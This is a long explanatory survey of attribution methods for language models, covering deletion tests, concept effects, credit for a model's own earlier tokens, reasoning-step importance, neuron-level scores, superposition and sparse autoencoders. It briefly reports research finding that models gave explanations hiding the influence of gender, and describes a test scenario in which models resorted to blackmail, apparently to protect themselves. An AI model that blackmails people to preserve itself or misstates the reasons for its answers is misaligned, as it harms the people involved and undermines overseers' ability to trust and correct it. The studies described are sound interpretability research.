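If we compare feature sets by deleting the same number of top-scoring pieces from each and measuring how much the output changes, the test favors larger pieces because deleting them removes more text. In a 300-word passage with 15 sentences of equal length, deleting the top sentence removes 20 times as many words as deleting the top word. Deleting the sentence will almost certainly change the output more, even if the scores for words are more accurate.

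CafGa therefore plots the percentage of words deleted instead of the number of pieces. This removes the most obvious unfairness, but two prompts with the same number of missing words can still differ greatly. In a prompt of 15 sentences, deleting one 20-word sentence leaves the other 14 intact, while deleting the 20 highest-scoring words may damage all 15. The output may then change because the text is broken rather than because those words were important. But deleting a whole sentence also removes words that had no effect, and these count toward the 20% that MExGen's test allows.

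Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a similar problem in comparisons between scoring methods. Some tests keep each token with a probability equal to its score. These tests therefore keep more of the prompt for methods that give higher scores on average, and this alone makes the model's output closer to the original.

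Huang and Chan solve this by raising all the scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the tokens. If two tokens have scores of 0.8 and 0.4, the test keeps 60% of them on average. Squaring the scores gives 0.64 and 0.16, so the average falls to 40% while the order stays the same. They repeat the test for many shares between 0 and 1 and compare the resulting curves.

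An analyst could equalise the share of retained text in the same way when comparing words with sentences, but one text would still have scattered gaps and the other would be missing whole sentences. A fairer test would use the same edits for both explanations, such as deleting each sentence in turn, and check how well each explanation predicts the result. This would still answer only part of the question, because sentence scores can't be used to predict the effect of deleting a single word.

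### Effects of named concepts

Some causes of a model's output don't correspond to any single piece of the text. An applicant's gender may show in a first name, "he" and "his", and deleting one of these leaves the others. A review's opinion of the food may run through several sentences that also describe the service. Researchers find the effect of such a concept by rewriting the text so that only the concept changes, then comparing the model's outputs on the two versions.

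An early dataset for this purpose is *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022). It began with about 2,300 restaurant reviews. People rewrote them to change the opinion of one aspect, which could be the food, the service, the ambiance or the noise, and others checked the results. The full set has about 15,000 texts. The effect of a change on one review is

effect = f(rewritten review) − f(original review)

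where f is the model's output. If a model gives four stars to "Delicious food but slow service" and two stars to "Bland food but slow service", making the opinion of the food negative has an effect of −2. The average over many reviews gives the general effect of the concept. Abraham and colleagues used these measured effects to test explanation methods, by comparing each method's estimate with the difference between the two outputs.

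*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human editors with a language model and used concept effects to test whether models explain their own answers truthfully. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. With only the genders swapped, it preferred the other applicant, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned age and personal qualities but never gender.

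In the general method, the second language model lists the concepts in a question, suggests other values for each and writes a new version of the question for every value. The effect of concept C in question x is

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of D( P(answer | x with C = c′) ‖ P(answer | x) )

Here c′ is one of the other values, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the answers don't change, and about 0.42 when the genders are swapped in the nurse example. The divergence is never negative, so it gives the size of an effect but not its direction. The effects of different concepts also don't add up to the model's output, so they aren't an attribution in the sense that SHAP scores are.

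A reliable estimate for a single question would require many answers from the model. Matton and colleagues reduce the number needed with a statistical model that assumes similar concepts have effects of similar size within a dataset. They measure faithfulness as the correlation between each concept's effect and how often the language model's explanations imply that it mattered. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave explanations that hid the influence of some concepts. On medical questions, the explanations also misrepresented which pieces of evidence had affected the answer. These models are now old, but the method needs only a model's answers, so researchers can repeat it on newer ones.

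Concepts give the reader a short list in ordinary language, and the model always receives a complete text, but the analyst has to trust the rewriting. Matton and colleagues assume that each concept can change without affecting the others. This works for gender in the nurse question, where a few words have to change, but less well for an applicant's age if the text also mentions 30 years of experience. Changing the age to 26 then produces an impossible applicant, and correcting the experience too changes a second concept.

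The wording may change too. In Mohammadi's audit, blank lines alone changed the probability of an answer, so even a careful rewrite may move the output for reasons unrelated to the concept. An analyst can check this with paraphrases that leave every concept unchanged. A concept's effect is convincing only if it is clearly larger than the effect of these paraphrases.

An analyst who wants additive scores can use the concepts as the features in SHAP. Removing a concept then means rewriting the text so that a reader can no longer determine that concept from it, as Matton and colleagues do for single concepts. But SHAP needs a version for every subset of concepts, so ten concepts require 1,024 versions of one question, and the rewriter could accidentally change something else in any of them.

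### Is the list of concepts complete?

A list that leaves out gender can't show that gender decided the answer. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to measure how much a list misses. At one layer, the researchers replace the network's activations with activations that they reconstruct from the concepts alone, then let the rest of the network finish the prediction. They train the reconstruction to make these predictions as accurate as possible. Completeness is

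η = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the full model − accuracy of guessing)

If guessing is right 50% of the time, the full model 90% and the model with only the concepts 82%, completeness is (82 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.8. The concepts don't account for the remaining 0.2 of the full model's improvement over guessing.

ConceptSHAP, from the same paper, divides the completeness among the concepts using the Shapley formula, with the concepts as players and η as the value function. Suppose the completeness is 0.5 for the opinion of the food alone, 0.4 for the opinion of the service alone, and 0.8 for both together. Food adds 0.5 if it is included first and 0.4 if it is included second, so its score is the average, 0.45. The same calculation gives service 0.35. These scores describe how useful each concept is across a dataset, not what caused one output.

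Yeh and colleagues used the measure mainly for concepts extracted from a network's activations, but it can also apply to concepts that people name, provided someone labels the texts. A low value shows that something is missing from the list of concepts. A high value is harder to interpret, because a concept can predict the output without influencing it. If restaurants with good food also tend to have good service, a review's opinion of the food will partly predict a model's rating even if the model responds only to service. Rewriting only the opinion of the food would reveal this, because the rating would stay the same.

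Completeness also depends on the texts in the dataset. If the questions about flights differ only in their prices and travel times, those values determine the whole prompt. A list of just those values can then reach a completeness of 1, even if replacing a comma with a semicolon would change the model's answer.

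## What counts as a feature when the model reads its own output?

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next one. If x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

p(y₁ … y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

Every token in the answer except the last is first an output and then an input. An analyst explaining a token late in the answer has to decide whether the earlier ones can receive credit. The loan model doesn't raise this question, because nobody feeds the probability of default back into the table.

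### The Attribution Contract

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Giang Nguyen argues that attribution scores for a language model have no fixed meaning until the analyst has specified five things:

- the score, which is the number to explain, such as a token's probability or the logarithm of that probability
- what the analyst holds fixed
- the output, which may be one token, a phrase or the whole answer
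- the process that generates the text, which is usually one token after another, although diffusion models refine a whole text in stages
- the features that are eligible to receive credit

If the analyst holds a token fixed, the model still receives it, but the attribution method never switches it off or moves it towards a baseline, so the token gets no score.

Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". If both the English prompt and the earlier French words can receive credit for "noir", most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict what comes next. If the analyst holds the three French words fixed and lets only the prompt receive credit, most of it goes to "black". The model, the text and the attribution method are the same in both cases. The analyst could also explain the whole French sentence at once by summing the log-probabilities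 of its tokens.

Holding the earlier output fixed can also change how the prompt words rank. Suppose the value being explained is 6ab + 4c, where a and c are prompt words, b is the text written so far, and each goes from 0 to 1. If all three move together, Integrated Gradients gives 3 to a, 3 to b and 4 to c. If b stays at 1, a gets 6 and c still gets 4. The word a now ranks above c because it no longer splits the credit for the 6ab term with b.

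Nguyen measured these effects on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, using Integrated Gradients and 120 factual questions from a public dataset, with answers of at most 16 tokens. When every part of the input could receive credit, and ignoring whether that credit was positive or negative, the answer so far received 29% and the question 25%. The system prompt, which contains general instructions, received 10%, and the markers that separate the parts of a conversation received 36%.

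Holding the answer so far fixed changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.63, and on average 56% of the top five tokens stayed the same. Changing only the score being explained had a similar effect. Nguyen compared the rankings for a token's probability, its log-probability and its logit (the raw number that the model converts into a probability), and found correlations of 0.47 to 0.62. The probability and its logarithm give different rankings because Integrated Gradients averages over a path, and explaining the probability itself gives more weight to the points on the path where it is high.

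The exact percentages are less reliable than the changes in ranking. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token to a few of its many MLPs. This selection can jump abruptly along the path from the baseline to the input, and gradients don't capture the jump. Even with 200 steps along the path, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the true change in output was 47% of that change. Holding the selection of MLPs fixed reduced the gap to 17%. For 91% of the tokens explained, deleting the highest-scoring tokens first lowered the output faster than deleting tokens in random order, so the rankings were still informative.

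### The self-attribution fallacy

Suppose a model summarises a document and includes a false statement that isn't in the document. An analyst runs an attribution for the false word that can assign credit to both the document and the summary written so far, and most of the credit goes to the summary. The analyst might conclude that the document had nothing to do with the error. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy, the mistake of treating credit for the model's own earlier tokens as an answer to a question about the prompt.

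The scores may correctly show which tokens helped to predict the false word. To find out which part of the document contributed to it, the analyst has to hold the summary so far fixed and treat only parts of the document as features. With the first attribution, the analyst would look for a repair in how the model continues its own text, and with the second, in a passage of the document.

However, holding the summary fixed can hide an indirect cause. An ambiguous passage might lead the model to name the wrong company in its first sentence, and that name might then lead to a false statement in the third. With the first sentence fixed, the passage may get almost no credit for the false statement, even though the error started with the passage.

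Indirect effects probably matter more in longer answers than in the much shorter ones that gave Nguyen's 29%. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, divided credit among internal features of Qwen3-4B at each position in the text. Features at the model's own tokens received about as much credit as those at the prompt's tokens by the 25th token of the answer, and 55% of the total by the 30th.

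The share is even larger when the model writes long reasoning. Pan, Liu and colleagues (*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, 2026) tested Qwen3 8B on a task that requires finding several facts scattered through a long text. As the reasoning got longer, its share of the credit for the final answer rose from about 80% to over 90%. When they ranked only the prompt tokens, the fraction of the relevant ones that ranked in the top 10% fell from 26% to below 10%, so removing the model's own tokens from the list afterwards doesn't solve the problem.

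### Passing credit back to the prompt

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, a method that traces these indirect effects in three steps. The experiments use sentences as the units.

1. For each sentence the model wrote, an existing attribution method scores every earlier sentence, whether it is in the prompt or in the answer.
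2. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
3. Whenever one of the model's own sentences has received credit, CAGE passes that credit on to the sentences before it, in proportion to their scores, until all of it has reached the prompt.

Take the prompt "A box holds 12 eggs. Ana buys 3 boxes and eats 4 eggs. How many are left?" The model writes "She bought 36 eggs" and then answers "32". Suppose the answer gives 0.8 of its credit to the model's own first sentence and 0.2 to the prompt's second. If the model's sentence divides its credit equally between the first two prompt sentences, the totals are

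- "A box holds 12 eggs": 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4
- "Ana buys 3 boxes and eats 4 eggs": 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

With direct credit alone, the first sentence would get nothing. For longer texts, let A be the table of all the rescaled scores. The total credit is then

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, A covers direct effects, A² covers routes through one intermediate sentence, and so on.

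Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and compared it with adding up direct credit alone. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into maths problems and counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the credit was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40% and a maximum of 134%. But this measure favours an even division of credit, which passing credit back tends to produce. The deletion tests don't have this bias, and CAGE did better in all 120 of them, with average gains of 11% to 16%.

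Because CAGE's shares always add up to 1, all the credit ends up in the prompt, even if the model answered from something it had memorised in training. For the false statement in the summary, CAGE would divide the credit among the prompt's sentences even if none of them had led to the error. A sentence that made the output less likely gets zero, the same as an irrelevant one. Walker and Ewetz found that without the rules that shares must add up to 1 and can't be negative, credit could grow out of control or change sign repeatedly as it moved through the text.

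CAGE also assumes that a sentence passes credit back to its sources in the same proportions, however later sentences use it. If a sentence contains a name and a number and the answer uses only the number, the source of the name still gets credit.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the whole response at once, including the reasoning, so it doesn't have to pass credit from sentence to sentence. It computes the response's log-probability with the original prompt, then again with the chosen prompt tokens replaced by an end-of-text marker, and divides the difference among those tokens. The response is the same in both runs, so it gets no credit, but the scores include the prompt's effect on every step of the reasoning. Scores can be negative, and if the replacement barely changes the log-probability, there is little credit to divide.

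On Qwen3 8B, DeltaTrace had the best average result of seven methods in 10 of 13 deletion tests. Those tests deleted tokens using the same end-of-text marker as DeltaTrace, which may have favoured it. DeltaTrace's scores also explain the exact wording of the response, so a prompt token can get credit for influencing phrasing that doesn't affect the answer.

### Reasoning steps as features

An analyst may instead want to know which parts of the written reasoning led to the answer. The features are then the reasoning steps. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) uses sentences as the steps, because paragraphs are more likely to combine several steps and tokens are less coherent. The study examined a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten difficult maths problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

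They first measured a sentence's effect by making the model answer immediately, 100 times just before the sentence and 100 times just after it, and compared the two distributions of answers. Sentences with calculations changed the answers most.

They then let the model finish its reasoning instead. For each sentence, they compared 100 continuations that kept it with 100 that started just before it, where the model could write something else. The effect of a sentence S is

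importance(S) = D( P(answer | a different sentence replaces S) ‖ P(answer | S) )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They counted only replacements that differed from S in meaning. By this measure, the most important sentences were plans and those in which the model expressed doubt or changed course.

The first measure has the model answer immediately after the sentence, while the second lets it continue reasoning. Suppose the model writes "I'll convert the number to decimal" and then does the conversion. The result of the conversion strongly affects an immediate answer, while the plan alone may not. But with the plan in place, the model will probably do the conversion in most continuations, so removing one line of the conversion changes little. Bogdan and colleagues prefer the second measure because it counts the calculations that follow as part of the plan's effect. An analyst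 looking for an arithmetic mistake may find the first more useful.

Removing a step is also hard because models often express the removed idea again later in the reasoning, as Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches*. They therefore resampled until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the rest of the text. They applied this to a test scenario in which four models resorted to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. When they replaced a sentence only once, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. When they removed the idea completely, plans had more effect on the decision, while statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost none.

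A much larger study suggests that many reasoning steps have little effect on the answer. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the numbers in each step and measured how much the probability of the original answer shifted. They tested each step once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too, then averaged the sizes of the two effects. On a standard set of maths problems, the average effect was at most 0.005 for about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, one of the largest open models, and for nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B.

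Another model, Nemotron3-Super-120B, kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of the steps was removed. However, Zhao and colleagues also make the model answer immediately after each step, so their scores may understate how much plans matter. The removal test doesn't rule this out, because the calculations that a plan led to can remain in the text after the plan is removed.

### What remains arbitrary

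Nguyen acknowledges that the choice of setting depends on the purpose, so the contract doesn't determine it. Sometimes the purpose is clear. Someone checking whether a document misled a model, for example, should make the document eligible. But if a model writes two pages of reasoning and then rejects a job applicant, "Why was I rejected?" could be a question about the application, the reasoning or both. Specifying the five parts tells the applicant which question the scores answer, but it may not be the question the applicant meant.

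Two analysts who agree on all five parts can still get different scores, because the contract doesn't specify the attribution method. They may choose different baselines, for example, or divide interactions differently. When two factors in a product both change, Liang and colleagues split the joint effect equally between the two changes, but the scores would also add up if either change got all of it.

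The response is usually one of many the model could have written. Cho and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to sample 500 different answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions. They found that answers with similar meanings could have very different attributions, and that answers with different meanings could have similar ones. An attribution for one answer may therefore not apply when the model gives the same answer in other words, even with every other choice fixed.

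## Why not use the network's neurons as features?

A language model has the same neurons for every input, so an analyst can average one neuron's scores over a million prompts. The boundaries between neurons are also already defined. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or about 459,000. An analyst can switch off a neuron without changing the text, which avoids giving the model sentences with gaps.

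### Neuron Shapley

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) uses the parts of a network as the players in the Shapley formula. Its main example is Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. Each filter detects one pattern everywhere in an image and counts as one neuron. The value function is the network's accuracy on a batch of images when only some of the filters are working, so the scores describe the network in general rather than one output. The paper removes a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of validation images. The filter then passes on no information about the current image, but the later layers still receive a typical amount of signal.

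They estimate the scores by removing filters one at a time in random orders, with two shortcuts. They end each pass once the network no longer works, because removing the remaining filters would change almost nothing. They also stop sampling a filter once it is clear whether it belongs in the top 100. On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the second shortcut reduced the samples needed from around 100,000 per filter to fewer than 10,000 for most filters.

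Ghorbani and Zou found that removing the ten highest-scoring filters from Inception-v3 lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. They also found a few filters responsible for a face-recognition model's bias against Black women. Switching them off reduced the bias without much loss of overall accuracy.

An analyst making a repair like this only needs to know which filters to switch off, but to explain an output to a reader, they also need to know what each high-scoring neuron represents.

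### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, list neurons that help Llama 3.1 8B choose between "have" and "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". One neuron in layer 30 activates positively at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino", and negatively on plural forms in other languages, such as the German "werden". Both involve plurals, so this neuron may have one broader meaning that is hard to put into words. According to automatically generated descriptions, a neuron in the last layer responds positively to words like "There" and "Here", and negatively to the letter "G" in text about train stations, which have no obvious link.

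An analyst could separate these responses by treating each neuron as two players, one for positive and one for negative activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) do this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, but some of the halves still have several meanings. When Google's Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 activate, and none is specific to red.

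Neurons that respond in multiple unrelated contexts seem to be common. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first published in 2024, reports that this was typical of the 50 random neurons researchers inspected in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Superposition

A neuron can be polysemantic simply because the network's internal features don't line up with its neurons, even when there are only as many features as neurons. Suppose two neurons represent one feature by the activations (1, 1) and another by (1, −1). Each neuron responds to both features, but a later layer can recover each feature exactly by adding or subtracting the two activations.

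Superposition is different because the network represents more features than it has neurons. This is useful in a model like Gemma 2 2B, which has about 240,000 neurons but was trained on about 2 trillion tokens of text containing far more than 240,000 facts.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in a network small enough to understand completely. It compresses n features into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover the features:

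h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x contains the values of the n features, h contains the m numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. Each feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the sum runs over all features and examples, and Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

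When a network represents five features with only two numbers, the result depends on the features' sparsity, which is how often each one is zero. If the features are never zero, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At a sparsity of 80%, it represents four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, with directions that point to the corners of a pentagon.

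To explain this, Elhage and colleagues look at examples in which a single feature is active. If that feature has the value 1, the loss, added up over the possible choices of feature, is

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second sum is the interference, the false signal that an active feature i causes in the output for another feature j.

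We can calculate the interference for a pentagon whose directions all have length 1, with no bias. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, and cos 72° is 0.31. The others are 144° apart, and cos 144° is −0.81, which ReLU turns into zero. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the network returns 1 for it, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and 0 for the other two. The squared error is 2 × 0.31², or 0.19, while dropping the feature would give an error of 1. A network with slightly longer directions and a negative bias can remove this error, but a feature with a value of 0.5 is then returned as 0.28.

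The pentagon works much less well when several features are active together:

| Active features, each with the value 1 | Output for 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When features 1 and 3 are active, the strongest output is for feature 2, which is absent. When all five are active, their directions cancel out and the network returns nothing. At 90% sparsity, two or more features are active in only 8% of examples, so these errors do less harm than dropping features would. This rises to 26% of examples at 80% sparsity, and with no sparsity all five features are active in every example.

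ReLU is essential because it removes the negative interference. Elhage and colleagues show that without it, the network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. Even with ReLU, the network may not represent every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) considers features that are all equally important and finds an intermediate phase in which their directions already overlap but the network still drops some of them.

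Larger networks have room for many more features, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues think it is very unclear which of these results generalise to real networks. The toy network shows that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but not how much of it a language model has.

### What a neuron's score can't show

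The two numbers in h aren't strictly neurons, because no nonlinearity acts on them separately, but they illustrate the problem with using neurons as features for attribution. Suppose feature 1 points along the first axis. If feature 1 has the value 0.62 and the others are zero, h is (0.62, 0). If features 2 and 5 both have the value 1 and the others are zero, h is also (0.62, 0), because their contributions to the second number cancel. Everything the network computes from h is the same in both cases, so an attribution method that scores these two numbers gives the same scores in both cases. We can't tell from the scores whether feature 1 mattered or features 2 and 5 did.

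A single property can also be spread over many neurons. In the toy network, feature 2 gives h the values 0.31 and 0.95, so the credit for it is split between the two numbers. In a language model, the credit may be split among dozens of neurons, each with a score too small to notice.

An analyst working with a table can solve this by merging related columns into one player. This is harder with neurons, because a polysemantic neuron belongs to several groups at once. The Shapley formula treats each player as either present or absent, so it can't keep the part of a neuron that serves one property and remove the part that serves another.

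### Neurons and learned features compared on facts

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, and an analyst can use those directions as features instead of neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared these features with neurons in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For factual questions, they removed the units (features or neurons) most involved in an answer and measured what fraction of its probability the correct answer lost. They also asked GPT-4o mini to predict each unit's activations, and measured the unit's interpretability by how well the predictions correlated with the real activations.

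The best learned features came from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. Removing them reduced the probability by about 85%, about 1.9 times the reduction from removing neurons. Removing only the most active feature reduced it by about 60%, roughly three times the reduction from removing one neuron. These features had an interpretability score of about 0.6, around four times the score for neurons.

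Chen and colleagues then tested whether learned features help to erase private information. They taught the models 1,500 invented facts, such as a person's Social Security number, and set selected weights to zero to remove them again:

| Result after erasure | Learned features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to answer the private question | about 0.8 | about 0.65 |
| Still fails when the question is reworded | about 0.7 | about 0.25 |
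| Answers unrelated questions correctly | about 0.7 | about 0.2 |

The learned features did better on every measure, but the comparison wasn't equal, because the residual stream contains the results of all earlier layers, while each neuron belongs to one. Features learned from the neurons' own activations are a fairer comparison. Removing them had about 10% less effect than removing the residual-stream features, but still much more than removing neurons. The removal methods also differed. The researchers set neurons to zero, but removed a learned feature by replacing the activations with a reconstruction from the remaining features. Errors in the reconstruction may have lowered the probability further. The interpretability scores and the erasure test don't depend on these removals, so they are better evidence that neurons are poor units for facts.

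### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

A small number of neurons might be enough to produce a particular behaviour, even if single neurons are hard to interpret. Earlier researchers had found that circuits, the parts of a network that each carry out one task, were much larger when made of neurons than when made of learned features. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to two technical choices.

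Arora and colleagues changed which values count as neurons. Earlier comparisons used the numbers that an MLP adds to the running total, while they used the activations just after the nonlinearity, φ(W₁x + b₁). This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also changed how neurons are scored, replacing Integrated Gradients with RelP, which holds parts of the network's nonlinear steps fixed at their values for the current input. RelP therefore needs only one gradient calculation, compared with ten for Integrated Gradients in their tests, and the scores still add up.

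They tested the circuits on sentences in which Llama 3.1 8B has to choose a singular or plural verb. Let m be the difference between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong verb. They keep the neurons in a circuit C, replace all others with their average activations, and calculate

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(full model) − m(∅)]

where m(∅) is the difference when every neuron is replaced. If m is 5 for the full model, 0 with every neuron replaced and 4.5 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. They also do the reverse, replacing only the circuit, to check that little of the ability remains without it. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, close to what learned features achieved, without the cost of training a sparse autoencoder.

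These sentences follow simple templates, and 200 neurons are still a lot to read. When the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method found 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 of them with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer. One neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. So a few neurons have clear roles, but Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit is too large to interpret easily.

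In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for small groups of neurons without choosing a task first. They ran the same model on ten million prompts, recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer, and grouped neurons that appeared together unusually often. On another ten million prompts, they tested whether removing a group changed the prediction, and whether keeping the group but removing the other neurons in the same layers preserved it. They always left in place a few neurons that ranked among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts.

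One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Keeping only those six and four of the neurons that are always left in place, out of the 86,016 in their layers, has little effect on most predictions. Scores based on removing one neuron at a time would be close to zero for all six, because the others compensate for the missing one. The Shapley formula would give them credit, because it also counts subsets in which the others are absent.

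With groups of up to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They could do so for at least 12 layers on 3.3% of prompts. Most of the groups handle common phrases or suppress particular words, and only 3.7% of those they classified retrieve information or compute something. They looked only at the last position in each prompt, and their method may miss groups, so the true figures could be higher. But the groups they found leave most predictions unexplained, particularly the kind a reader would want explained, such as those that require retrieving information or computing something.

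### Where neurons and learned features coincide

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP using a few learned features at a time. Many of those features were close copies of single neurons, with similar input and output directions. In the late layers of four Gemma 3 models, these copies accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations.

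*Scaling Monosemanticity* found that 82% of learned features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron. This and the 58% to 83% figure can both be right, because the first is a share of features and the second is a share of activations, and the copies are active more than ten times as often as other features. The features in *Scaling Monosemanticity* also came from Claude's residual stream, where the results of many layers mix. Neither finding shows that neurons are good features throughout a model.

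Copies are rare in early layers. Neurons are also poor detectors of specific two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best unit for each of 1,500 phrases and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the phrase. It did for 76% of the learned features and almost none of the neurons. Even when a neuron has a clear meaning, that meaning often holds only at high activations. At lower activations, neurons were harder to interpret than learned features, so a neuron's label may be wrong on an ordinary prompt.

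How well neurons work as features also depends on the type of model. In Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, the best neuron matched the phrase 20% of the time. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) also found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are less polysemantic than those in ordinary models. It suggests using a whole expert, one of the alternative MLPs in a layer, as the unit of explanation.

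### Training a model to have cleaner neurons

Another option is to change the network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models at OpenAI in which most weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

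The models learned to write Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything else at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The whole circuit has nine connections.

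In another task, the model decides whether to close one bracket or two. Its circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did, even in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behavior on new inputs is stronger evidence for an explanation than finding a small circuit.

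The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones. Some neurons in the sparse models are still polysemantic, especially in complex tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

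To explain an existing, ordinary model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a second task had a weaker effect. The ordinary and sparse models had only four layers, so it is unclear whether the method would work for a large language model.

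## Can the features be learned from the network's activations?

A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the features that a layer holds in superposition, without changing the language model. It learns a long list of directions, a few of which add up to the layer's activations on any given text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried this on a very small language model with 512 neurons in a single MLP layer. Cunningham and others tried the method at about the same time.

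### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be the activations at one position in the text. The encoder gives every feature i on the list an activation fᵢ, which is zero or positive:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

The decoder then rebuilds the original activations from the features:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, which always has length 1, and Wₑ, b and bₑ are learned numbers. Training minimises the loss

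L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

over a large sample of activations, 8 billion in this case. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, makes every active feature costly, and λ sets how costly. Without it, a list with more directions than neurons could rebuild the activations perfectly in countless ways, most of them meaningless.

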